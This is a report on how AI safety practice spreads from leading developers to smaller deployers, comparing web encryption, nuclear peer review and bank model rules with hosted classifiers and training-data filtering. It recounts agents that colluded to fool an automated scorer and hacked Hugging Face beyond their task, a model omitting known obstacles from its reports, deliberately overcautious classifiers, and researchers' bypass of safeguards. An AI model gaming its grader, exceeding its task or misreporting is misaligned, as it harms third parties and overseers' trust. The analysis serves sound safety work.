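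All these percentages depend on assumed inputs. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes the numbers as a scenario rather than estimates. Nobody has measured how much a year of safety research reduces the chance of a catastrophe, or shown that followers learn half as fast. The model also describes rival developers, so little of it applies to a clinic that fine-tunes someone else's AI model. It shows that a rule can lower the risk from the leader while raising the overall risk, but not how likely that is.

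### Leaders as a source of risk

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what they did. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were impossible, and the agents assigned to them began to look for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and organised joint projects to fool the automated scorer. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task but went ahead.

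Even a company with a great deal of safety capacity can misjudge a warning, as OpenAI did before its agents breached Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27, and that the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. The agents also got into other companies' systems, including those of a customer of the cloud provider Modal Labs. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

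Less careful actors played no part in causing the Hugging Face incident. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimates in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. Better safeguards for deployers would therefore have made no difference.

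The incident also exposes a weakness in the example with 33 developers, which counts each company once and so understates how much the leaders do. Few followers could afford to run tens of thousands of agents in a single experiment. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic has disclosed similar incidents and that METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies. Nobody has a comparable count for followers, whose internal tests get much less outside scrutiny. The public record on OpenAI is also incomplete. Greenblatt notes that the investigators' agreement with the company covered the agents' behaviour but not the effectiveness of its safeguards.

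People also misuse the leaders' closed models. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 targets. According to State of AI, the model carried out 80 to 90% of the operation. A later Anthropic report covers cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. In another, suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters criminal group took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. Anthropic concludes that unsophisticated attackers can now carry out advanced attacks.

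The report also covers biology. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes how Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application to study changes that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. A terrorist probably wouldn't start by applying for a grant, so this case may be better evidence about risky research than about weapons.

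It is debatable which actors the risk in these cases came from. The attackers were users, who count as unwilling laggards under this argument's definitions. But they relied on a leader's model, and in several cases its safeguards stopped them only after they had done damage. Some of the ShinyHunters affiliates also stole companies' access keys to AI models and used one of them for about three weeks, so weak security at a deployer helped criminals misuse a leader's model. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* considers how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could all contribute to the same attack.

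Anthropic can report these cases because it can see how customers use its models. Nobody can watch private use of open-weight models this way, so we can't infer from the number of documented cases which kind of model criminals use more. Anthropic was also able to cut the attackers off. It found no malicious use of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of illicit distillation. This is some evidence that strong safeguards work on a hosted model, though the evidence comes from the company that built them.

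### Whether leaders can defend everyone else

If leaders have the best systems, they may be able to protect people from laggards' systems, for example by finding software flaws before criminals do or by designing vaccines. Safety would then be closer to a best-shot good, and the leaders' work could make up for a great deal of carelessness elsewhere.

Varian's analysis of attackers and defenders suggests when this would work. The chance of a successful attack depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. If defence is easy relative to what the defender could lose, and attack is hard relative to what the attacker could gain, the attacker gives up. If the reverse is true, the defender has to do everything it can and the attacker still keeps trying. Leaders can therefore help most by making defence easier for ordinary organisations.

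The Russian case Anthropic reported shows that AI can also make defence harder. Security companies used to slow spies down by learning to recognise their malware, which forced the spies to write new tools. This group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and rebuild it until they no longer did. Anthropic says this shifts the burden back to defenders.

Gan's model depends heavily on the leader's ability to defend others. The 29% risk after a 12-month pause assumes that the leader, once it finishes, can end the danger from the follower, perhaps through a defensive intervention. Gan states that this is an assumption. Without it, nearly all the benefit of the pause disappears, since the risk is 94% after the same pause and 99% with no pause.

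Defence is likely to fail when an attack spreads faster than the response. A leader's system might design a vaccine within days, but people would still have to test, manufacture and deliver it while the disease spread. Software fixes have the same problem on a smaller scale. Defence therefore depends heavily on how well prepared the rest of society is.

The leaders also can't be relied on as defenders if their own systems are attacking. Hugging Face relied partly on a follower's model, GLM-5.2, to defend against OpenAI's agents.

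## How safety practices reached weaker firms in other industries

Website owners, nuclear plant operators, banks and small businesses have all faced dangers that more skilled organisations already knew how to reduce. In some cases, good practice reached nearly everyone within a few years of a particular change. In others, it has spread slowly or declined. These differences offer some guidance on what might work for AI.

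### Web encryption

HTTPS is the encrypted version of the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages. Without it, anyone who controls part of the network between a visitor and a website can read or alter what they send each other. HTTPS dates from the mid-1990s, but in 2015 browsers still loaded 55–70% of pages without it, according to *Let's Encrypt*, by Aas, Barnes and colleagues.

To use HTTPS, a website's owner needs a certificate, a file from an organisation that browsers trust, which vouches for the site's identity. In 2015 the five largest sellers charged an average of $178 a year for a basic one. The owner also had to generate a cryptographic key, prove control of the site and configure the server. This often took over an hour and had to be repeated every year or so. Many people blindly followed a tutorial. Aas and colleagues cite a 2013 study which found that only 45% of certificates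 were correctly configured.

Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit service, began giving free certificates to the public in December 2015. A company called StartCom had offered free certificates for non-commercial use since 2011, but it charged owners to cancel one. The bigger change was that software on the owner's server could now request, install and renew a certificate automatically. Let's Encrypt also made its certificates expire after 90 days, partly to encourage owners to automate renewal, since few would want to do it by hand every quarter. Squarespace and Shopify, which host websites for small businesses, built the service into their own products, so shop owners could have encryption without knowing anything about certificates.

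By 2019, 72–95% of page loads in Google's Chrome browser used HTTPS. ISRG (2025), the organisation that runs Let's Encrypt, reports that the worldwide share in Firefox rose from below 30% to around 80% in about five years and has stayed there since. The US share is close to 95%. ISRG's annual report (2025) puts the share at 39% when Let's Encrypt launched, so the size of the rise depends somewhat on the measure and starting date, but it was large in every case.

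Browser makers also put pressure on website owners. Chrome began labelling some unencrypted pages "not secure" in January 2017, and all of them in July 2018. The labels showed visitors a weakness they hadn't been able to see before, so owners who did nothing risked losing customers. The warnings and the free certificates came within a few years of each other, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Both were probably necessary, because the warnings gave indifferent owners a reason to encrypt their sites and the free certificates gave them an easy way to do it.

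In May 2019 ISRG, which runs Let's Encrypt, had 13 full-time staff and had already issued certificates for 223 million domain names. Knowledge of encryption may be as concentrated now as it was in 2015, but website owners no longer need it. Similarly, a few companies could still hold most of the AI safety capacity while the risk from less careful deployers became much less worrying.

### Nuclear power

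In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut the flow of cooling water, and part of the reactor's core melted. Operators at a plant of similar design had dealt with the same kind of fault in 1977, but the lesson never reached Three Mile Island.

By the end of 1979 the American companies that ran nuclear plants had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. About every two years, INPO inspects each plant with a team that includes staff from other companies' plants. It shares each plant's grade with the companies' chief executives, but not with the public. It also circulates reports of equipment failures and other operating experience, so a lesson like the one from 1977 would now be much more likely to reach other plants.

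Operators had strong reasons to care about one another's competence. Another serious accident could have turned the public and regulators against every plant in the country. Federal law also makes every reactor's operator contribute if the damage from an accident at any of them exceeds that plant's own insurance. In Varian's terms, nuclear power's reputation was close to a weakest-link good, but INPO let careful operators work on improving the careless ones instead of lowering their own standards.

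The industry's insurer and its regulator also reinforced peer pressure. The mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of INPO, describes the regulator's role at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO criticised the plant for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut it down after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a scathing assessment of its management, and the top executives left. INPO could identify a weak operator long before the regulator acted, but it seems to have needed the regulator's power to change one that was unwilling to listen.

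INPO had some advantages that would be hard to reproduce. It dealt with a few dozen companies, all of which already employed engineers. Most were regional monopolies at the time, so an operator did not lose customers by helping another run its plant better.

### Banks and the models they buy

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and how much capital to hold, and they buy many of these models from other companies. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, wrote *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7. It set out how supervisors expected banks to manage the risk that a model is wrong or that staff misuse it.

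The main idea was "effective challenge", in which informed people with no stake in a model look for its faults and get them corrected. The regulators said this requires incentives, competence and influence, the last two of which are also part of safety capacity. The longer text, the OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), states that the staff who control model risk should have the power to restrict a model's use.

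A bank that bought a model still had to do this work. The regulators expected it to obtain the seller's test results, learn the model's limitations and check how well the model performed for its own customers. If the seller kept the code secret, the bank could vary the inputs to see how the outputs changed, or compare the model with another one. The medical software firm could similarly give its fine-tuned model and the original the same harmful requests, which would expose the drop in refusals that Seth and colleagues found. A small bank did not necessarily need its own model developers, but it had to make sure that a purchased model suited its business.

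It is hard to tell how well this worked, because bank examinations are confidential and outsiders cannot count the banks that challenged their models properly. But examiners visit banks regularly, so a bank that fell short of the guidance could expect them to raise the problem. Some writers cite arrangements like this to argue that companies using AI need their own experts.

On April 17, 2026, the regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The revision keeps effective challenge and still treats validating purchased models as important. But the regulators expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they say that failing to follow it will not by itself lead to supervisory criticism. They can still act against a bank if its poor model management is unsafe or breaks the law. The guidance excludes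 generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which announced the change to national banks, said the regulators planned to ask for information on how banks use AI.

In November the OCC partly filled the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners named after the US government's current term for AI. It suggests that a bank's controls could depend on the harm a system might do rather than on how advanced it is. A simple agent that can start payments may need tighter controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. This advice is sensible, but Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that the framework creates no enforceable standards or new expectations for banks. The umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise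 about 79% of American banks, has also published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

A duty of this kind can make an organisation acquire expertise if it can afford to, but doesn't make the expertise cheaper. Regulators had to set lower requirements for small banks from the start and have since lowered them further. The duty also lasts only as long as the regulator's commitment to it, whereas free website certificates would keep renewing automatically even if every browser dropped its warnings.

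### The security poverty line

Around 2011 the security analyst Wendy Nather began writing about a "security poverty line", below which an organisation cannot protect itself adequately against hackers. Such organisations are short of money and skilled staff, and they have little influence over their suppliers. A dentist's practice, for example, cannot insist that a software company fix a flaw, as a large bank can.

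The British government publishes free security guides for small firms, and since 2014 it has run Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme built around five basic controls. Yet its *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2023* found that the share of businesses with a policy of installing security updates within 14 days had fallen from 43% in 2021 to 31% in 2023, and the share with up-to-date firewalls across their networks had fallen from 78% to 66%. The smallest businesses accounted for most of the decline.

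These figures may exaggerate the problem a little, because a firm whose computers update themselves can be well protected without having a policy. This also suggests that protection works better when it doesn't rely on the firm to act. A small shop might have an encrypted website because Shopify took care of it, but an office computer that nobody has updated since the spring, even though the owner has the same skills and budget in both cases. A guide tells the owner what to do, but someone still has to find the time to do it, check that nothing else has broken and remember to do it again next month. The work is also easy to put off, because nothing happens when it goes well.

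The checklist that Gao and colleagues recommend for AI developers would probably help people as well qualified as their interviewees. Experience in cybersecurity suggests it would help firms below the security poverty line much less.

### Conditions for spread

| Condition | Web encryption | Nuclear power | Banks' models | Small-firm security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and skill needed | Almost none since automation | High, but operators could afford them | High, with less expected of small banks | Low for one control, high for all of them together |
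| Safe option is the default | Yes, on many hosting platforms | No | No | Only in products that update themselves |
| Failure is visible | Yes, to every visitor | To inspectors and other chief executives | To examiners | Usually not before an attack |
| Peers share the loss | Hardly | Yes | Only in a crisis | Hardly |
| Somebody can exclude or penalise laggards | Browser makers | The regulator and the insurer | Regulators, though less readily since 2026 | Occasionally a large customer or an insurer |
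| How far the practice spread | About 80% of page loads | Every US operator joined INPO | No public count | 31% of UK firms had a prompt update policy in 2023 |

No practice met every condition. HTTPS spread even though one website's owner loses almost nothing when another site's visitors are spied on, and INPO succeeded although running a nuclear plant well is difficult and expensive. HTTPS seems to have spread because it became so easy that people could adopt it without understanding it. INPO seems to have succeeded because nuclear operators were few enough to inspect and a powerful regulator backed the inspectors. Small-firm security has neither advantage. Four cases can't establish a general rule, and a different selection might point to other conditions, but these suggest some things to look for in AI.

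The comparison is most hopeful on cost and skill. *Building Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues, 2024) compares AI safety with HTTPS and with the digital signing of software, which lets users check that nobody has tampered with a program. Signing spread quickly after hackers compromised the software company SolarWinds in 2020. The researchers, who work at the software company Red Hat, credit both successes largely to free, easy-to-use tools such as Let's Encrypt and the signing tool Sigstore. They think better tools could spread safer practice in AI too. But the tools that repaired the medical model still need someone who can calibrate them, so they are more like the HTTPS certificates of 2015 than the automated certificates that came later.

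Sidhpurwala and colleagues also see an obstacle that HTTPS did not face. Making an AI model safer may mean limiting what it can do, and companies racing to improve their models may be unwilling to accept that. Successful security practices have usually been separate from a product's main features, so companies could adopt them without making the product worse. Encryption, for example, hardly slows a typical website.

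This trade-off is more serious for some safeguards than others. Repairing the medical model's refusals left its exam score intact, so the firm would have lost nothing it was selling. But a security team would have good reason to avoid a model that refuses every hacking task. The practices most likely to spread as HTTPS did are therefore those that don't take away anything an ordinary deployer wants. Such practices may protect clinics and banks a good deal, but may do less for businesses whose legitimate work resembles an attack.

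Failure is harder to see in AI than on the web. A browser can instantly check whether a certificate is valid, but Sidhpurwala and colleagues point out that people may disagree about whether a model's answer is harmful, and that this judgment can change as society does. Software flaws also have a shared numbering system, which lets a company scan its computers for known problems. When Sidhpurwala and colleagues wrote, AI had no equivalent for safety faults, and many people who publish models had no clear process for receiving reports of them. Even a good safety label might not be enough. Aas and colleagues note that some web certificates involve stricter checks of the owner's identity, but that visitors neither noticed nor understood the difference, and browsers have largely stopped displaying it.

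Shared losses could motivate AI developers as they did nuclear operators, since a disaster at one company might bring strict rules for all of them. The Frontier Model Forum somewhat resembles INPO, but its members are leading developers, while INPO's value came from including the weakest operators too. The Forum also has no insurer or regulator that can enforce its advice. An organisation like INPO might be feasible for the few dozen companies that train capable models, if competitors were willing to inspect one another and antitrust law allowed it. It would not work for the many thousands who modify models, because nobody could find most of them to inspect them every two years.

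Browser makers had unusual power to exclude firms because almost every website visitor uses one of a few browsers. App stores, cloud companies and model-sharing sites have some of that power over AI, but a person running a downloaded model at home may not need any of them.

Safety practices can also spread too slowly. HTTPS had existed for two decades before free automated certificates appeared, and it then took about five more years to reach 80% of page loads. Open-weight models trail the leaders by only months, so a safeguard that took five years to spread would arrive several model generations too late, unless it was already in place when each model came out.

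### When the attacker owns the system

In all four cases, the people responsible for a system wanted it to be safe, or at least did not want it to fail. Website owners don't want strangers to read their customers' passwords, and no utility wants a meltdown. Such owners may be careless or short of money, but a cheap enough tool or a strong enough incentive can persuade them to adopt safer practices. The person responsible for an open-weight model, however, can be an attacker who wants it to help with a crime, and who can switch off any default and ignore any warning.

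HTTPS has the same limitation. It protects visitors from eavesdroppers on the connection but not from the website's owner. A criminal who copies a bank's website can get a free certificate for it as easily as anyone else, and the browser will then encrypt the passwords that victims send to the criminal. Aas and colleagues list this kind of fraud, called phishing, among the problems that Let's Encrypt has not solved.

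In nuclear power, governments restrict who may hold enriched uranium rather than relying on peer inspection to stop terrorists who already have it. The restrictions work because uranium is scarce, hard to make and difficult to move unnoticed, whereas anyone can copy published model weights.

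## Default safeguards supplied by developers and hosting services

A company that hosts an AI model can check requests, block dangerous answers and close the accounts of people who misuse the model. Its customers don't need to know how any of this works, much as shop owners using Shopify didn't need to understand encryption. These safeguards run on the host's computers, so customers cannot remove them the way someone with a copy of the weights can.

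### One request to a hosted model

Suppose the firm that sells software to clinics stops running its own model and instead sends questions through an API to Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic offers to everyone. A doctor asks about a poison that a patient may have swallowed.

Anthropic first checks that a request comes from a valid account. Classifiers then examine the request. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes these as smaller AI systems that look for potentially harmful requests and answers and stop the model from responding. If the request gets through, the model may still decline to answer because of its training. Classifiers also check the answer as the model writes it, and can stop it partway through. Anthropic keeps a record of the exchange and later looks for patterns of misuse, and may close an account if it finds them. For Fable 5, Forrester's *How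 Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* gives a mandatory retention period of 30 days.

| Step | Who runs it | What the deployer controls |
|---|---|---|
| Account check | Anthropic | Which of its own staff and customers can send requests |
| Classifier on the request | Anthropic | Nothing, unless Anthropic approves it for a less restricted model |
| The model's own refusal | Anthropic, through training | The system prompt, which can make refusals more or less likely |
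| Classifier on the answer | Anthropic | The message that users see when an answer stops |
| Record of the exchange | Anthropic | Any extra records of its own |
| Later enforcement | Anthropic | Action against its own users |

A default classifier can block a possibly dangerous answer, but the firm still needs to read the documentation to handle the block properly. In Claude's own apps, another Claude model automatically takes over, while on the API this switching is off until the customer configures it. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a blocked request comes back as a normal response with a code for the reason, not as an error. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* adds that customers must write their own message for the user if a classifier stops an answer partway. Software that checks only for errors might therefore show the doctor half a sentence and no explanation.

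Several layers of safeguards are better than one because each can fail. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's answers would comply with its harassment policy even without the safeguards around the model. That leaves about 466 violations per million answers, so a clinic would see very few, but a service with hundreds of millions of users would see many.

The estimate also applies only to ordinary conversations, and attackers succeed much more often. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, found that sophisticated attackers with ten attempts got past models' safeguards about half the time. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of only 7% per attempt would produce that result. But a host can notice someone who keeps trying, so keeping records and closing accounts is useful even when the classifiers are good.

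### How defaults differ between hosts

Anthropic runs classifiers on most of its recent models, from Fable to the much smaller Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a "layered safety stack" for hacking risks. However, OpenAI's API documentation, *GPT-6.2*, lists moderation under specialised models, with a separate guide. Deployers that want to screen users' messages with the moderation model apparently have to send the messages to it themselves.

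Cloud platforms add filters of their own. In 2025, Microsoft's Azure filtered requests to OpenAI models and the models' answers for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm by default, and customers needed Microsoft's approval to switch the filters off completely. Amazon's Bedrock offered comparable filters, but each customer had to set them up. Google let developers loosen most of the filters on its Gemini models, but not those that protect children. A firm that moved a product from one platform to another could therefore lose some filters even if it kept the same model.

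Hosts that offer fine-tuning can screen the customer's data, test the finished model, or do both. OpenAI screened training data for harmful material when it opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in 2023. By 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft were also testing fine-tuned models for harmful answers before customers could use them. Testing the finished model is more useful to an honest firm, whose data would pass any screening. The firm also learns, without running its own tests, whether the model has stopped refusing some harmful requests.

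Such a test still covers only what the host thought to include. A host that ran only general safety tests would probably have approved Seth and colleagues' lending model.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic offers its most capable model under two names, with different safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards, and anyone can use it. Mythos 5.2 has more permissive ones. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes. This partly answers the complaint that safeguards hinder defenders, since a security team can get the less restricted version if Anthropic verifies its identity.

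Everyone else gets classifiers that Anthropic deliberately makes overcautious. A request for a chain of working attacks is clearly dangerous, but a request to find flaws in a program could come from an attacker or a defender. For Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic aimed to block both, along with a band of probably harmless routine work that it calls a safety margin. Someone who slightly fools the classifiers will usually get help only with requests in that margin, which are of little use to an attacker.

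The US government was initially dissatisfied with this arrangement. Three days after the launch, it placed export controls on both models, having learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

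Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocked the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, and public access resumed on July 1. Anthropic also reports that CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. A host can repair a safeguard for every customer in less than three weeks, without those customers needing any expertise. But all the customers lost access to the model during that time, which would be serious for a hospital that relied on it.

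The suspension may have been out of proportion to the danger. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model. Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, to score each bypass on four things:

- how much ability it gives an attacker beyond what existing tools provide
- how many kinds of attack it works for
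- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone else could find it

Amazon's bypass would score low on the first of these. A shared scale could help governments and companies decide which bypasses justify a suspension, although the companies that drafted it have an interest in fewer suspensions.

Fable's safeguards also inconvenience people who mean no harm. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that they trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. The classifier Anthropic added after the Amazon report flagged harmless coding and debugging more often. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but continued to block dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. The doctor's question about poison might still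 have come close to being blocked.

The next version, Fable 5.1, came out in September and had fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch. But paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that, in Anthropic's own results, the safeguards still lowered Fable 5.1's score on tasks unrelated to hacking in Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The loss is modest for most deployers, but a programmer who keeps running into it has a reason to try another company's model.

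Anthropic has changed what its safeguards are meant to block, as well as the margin of caution around it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September models states that Fable 5.1 will look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user. Three months earlier, the government had restricted Fable 5 after hearing that researchers had got it to do much the same thing. The change may be justified, since flaws must be found before they can be fixed. Still, a deployer that relies on default safeguards depends on the host's current judgement about what to allow, which can change with the next version.

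When the classifiers block Fable 5.1, a fallback model takes over, and that model needs safeguards too. paddo reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. An attack on a weaker model is less worrying, but the switch that lets honest users keep working also gives attackers another model to try.

### Products and the models inside them

A company can put a safeguard in a product that contains its model rather than in the model itself. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) makes this distinction. Training a model to refuse harmful tasks is a model-level measure, while limiting what a coding agent can reach on the user's computer is a product-level one.

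OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, which it released in November 2026, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). For example, a model might not mention that a file it needed was missing. OpenAI reports in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that instructions added in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

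A deployer that calls GPT-6.2 through the API probably doesn't get this protection. Codex gives the model the instructions along with the user's task, but an API deployer writes its own. Suppose the medical software firm builds an agent on GPT-6.2 to summarise patients' records. If one patient's blood test is missing, the agent may write a confident summary without mentioning the gap, and the doctor may assume the result was normal.

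The firm could write instructions like those in Codex, but it would have to know about the fault and check that its wording worked for medical records, which are not much like code. If OpenAI trained the fault out of the model instead, every customer would benefit, including those unaware of the fault.

Codex also limits the agent by default. OpenAI says that in the version built on GPT-5.2, the agent starts without network access and can edit files only in the user's current workspace. These limits would make it much harder for an attacker who hides instructions in a document to get the agent to send data elsewhere. Someone who builds an agent on the API has to create similar limits or find software that provides them.

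OpenAI lets Codex users relax both limits by allowing access to particular websites and by approving commands to run outside the protected environment when the model cannot run them inside. An experienced programmer can judge whether a command is safe to approve, but someone who doesn't understand it may well approve it anyway to get the task finished.

A product can also let customers benefit from a model they aren't allowed to use directly. Claude Security, which is available to all of Anthropic's enterprise customers, runs partly on Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic lets only vetted users access directly. A company with no security experts can therefore have a powerful model look for weaknesses in its own software without being able to use it on anyone else's.

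For a deployer with little expertise, buying a finished product is often safer than building one on an API. This depends on who made the product. For example, Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, was a finished product with no published safety evaluation.

### Free filters for people who host their own models

A firm that runs a downloaded model can add its own filters at no charge. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop with GitHub, cites Llama Guard as an example. Llama Guard, part of Meta's Purple Llama collection, is an open model that labels requests and answers as safe or unsafe. The deployer's software passes each message through Llama Guard, and the deployer chooses what happens to those labeled unsafe.

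Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST) is a nonprofit that develops and shares free safety software. It launched in February 2025 with backing from companies including Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox. That October, OpenAI worked with ROOST on the release of gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that classifies content according to a policy the deployer writes. A poisons helpline could use it to permit questions about overdoses that most filters would block. But someone at the helpline would still need to write a good policy and check that the model applied it correctly, so the tool supplies only part of the expertise the helpline may lack.

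Showing that people use these tools is much harder than showing that the tools exist. HubSpot uses Purple Llama, but hardly any of the image-editing tools that AI Forensics audited had moderation. Many of those tools' makers presumably didn't want moderation, so this is poor evidence about clinics and banks. It does show that making filters free is not enough to get them installed, and small firms' record on security updates suggests the same.

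False alarms may be one reason that firms leave filters off. In 2024, Meta reported that Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged about 4% of harmless answers on its own English-language test set. Suppose a firm's model gives 100,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful. At that rate, the filter would flag about 4,000 harmless answers and at most 100 harmful ones, so nearly all its warnings would be wrong. The true rate would probably be lower, because test sets tend to contain more borderline cases than ordinary traffic. But even at 0.4%, the filter would wrongly flag about 400 answers.

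A large company can pay people to review flagged answers or adjust the filter until the errors are tolerable. The fifteen-person firm is more likely to receive complaints from doctors, find that most of them are justified and turn the filter off. A default filter run by the host avoids this partly because the customer can't turn it off, and partly because the host sees enough traffic to improve it.

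### Where general filters fall short

Neither a host nor the maker of a free filter can allow for every deployer's circumstances. The same question about a lethal dose may come from a toxicologist or a teenager in distress, and the right answer depends on which. Some harmful answers also look harmless out of context. For example, a bank's model might write a polite letter turning down a loan because of the applicant's religion, and a classifier built to catch threats, abuse or attack code would not block it.

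Default safeguards help deployers who lack expertise but do little to stop people who want to do harm. If Fable refuses a criminal's request, the criminal can download GLM-5.3 or a model whose safeguards someone has already removed.

Even so, a hosted model's filter restrains a criminal who wants something that only that model can do, at least until an open-weight model can do it too.

Competition can also discourage hosts from supplying safeguards. Many companies can run the same open-weight model for paying customers, and Partnership on AI notes that they could monitor use much as an application's developer does. But filters use computing power, reviewers cost money, and false alarms annoy customers. A host that does without filters and reviewers can charge less, and its customers will see the lower price immediately but may not notice the missing safeguards until somebody misuses the model.

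## Safeguards built into the model itself

Anyone who downloads a model gets the weights without the host's filters or account checks. A developer can build protection into the weights in two ways, by training the model to refuse dangerous requests or by keeping it from having the knowledge to answer them.

A model that refuses questions about a pathogen may still have the answers, so an attacker who can modify the model only has to undo the refusal. If the model never learned about the pathogen, the attacker has to teach it, which takes more computing and a supply of the right text. Leaving out the knowledge also protects better against accidents, because fine-tuning on loan decisions, for example, can weaken a model's refusals but won't teach it virology.

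### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch with and without text related to biological weapons. They built a two-stage filter to find that text because people could not read hundreds of millions of documents.

The first stage searched for words on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on subjects close to bioweapons. More than 90% of the training documents contained too few of these words to be flagged and stayed in without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier estimated whether each flagged document contained the unwanted knowledge or only harmless biology that uses the same words. Because the classifier processed so few documents, it needed only about 0.83% as much computing as training the model.

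O'Brien and colleagues also tried a cruder version that skipped the classifier and discarded every document the search had flagged. This removed 8.42% of the documents from the main part of training and 9.36% from a final part that concentrated on specialised and higher-quality text. Using the classifier in the final part reduced the share removed there to 4.96%.

The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers tested them on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to bioweapons but not dangerous in itself. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right, so the researchers dropped questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second test, they removed the list of choices and measured the probability the model assigned to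 each answer separately.

On the second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. On multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, as intended, but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's processing of harmful material. Filtering did not measurably reduce the models' knowledge of other subjects.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the relevant science over 10,000 weight updates. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of biothreats at all, but it quickly made circuit breaking ineffective. This second result may matter more to a clinic or a bank.

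Filtering has no effect on information that the user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstract. It is unclear how much this would help an attacker, who could read the right paper without a model. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search the web better than novices. The same may be true of models, in which case a filtered model with a search tool would still be a worse assistant than an unfiltered one.

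Filtering also seems to work better against some dangers than others. Other researchers have found that removing toxic text from the training data can make it easier to get harmful answers from a model. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. Such a filter would therefore not have stopped the lending model from giving biased reasons for refusing loans.

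### What it costs to restore the knowledge

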